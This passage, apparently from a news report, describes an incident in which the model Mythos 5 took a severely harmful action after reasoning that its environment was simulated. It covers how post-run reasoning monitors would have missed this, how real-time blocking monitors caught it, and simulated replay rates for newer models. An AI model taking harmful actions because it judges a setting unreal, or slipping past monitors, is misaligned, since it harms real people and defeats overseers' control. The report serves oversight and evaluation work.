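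Someone else can make that check, but only with independent evidence. Anthropic tested automatic monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions while a model is running, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Testing whether newer models have improved is hard for a related reason. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they wrongly said this on the real internet. METR, an independent organisation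 that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.
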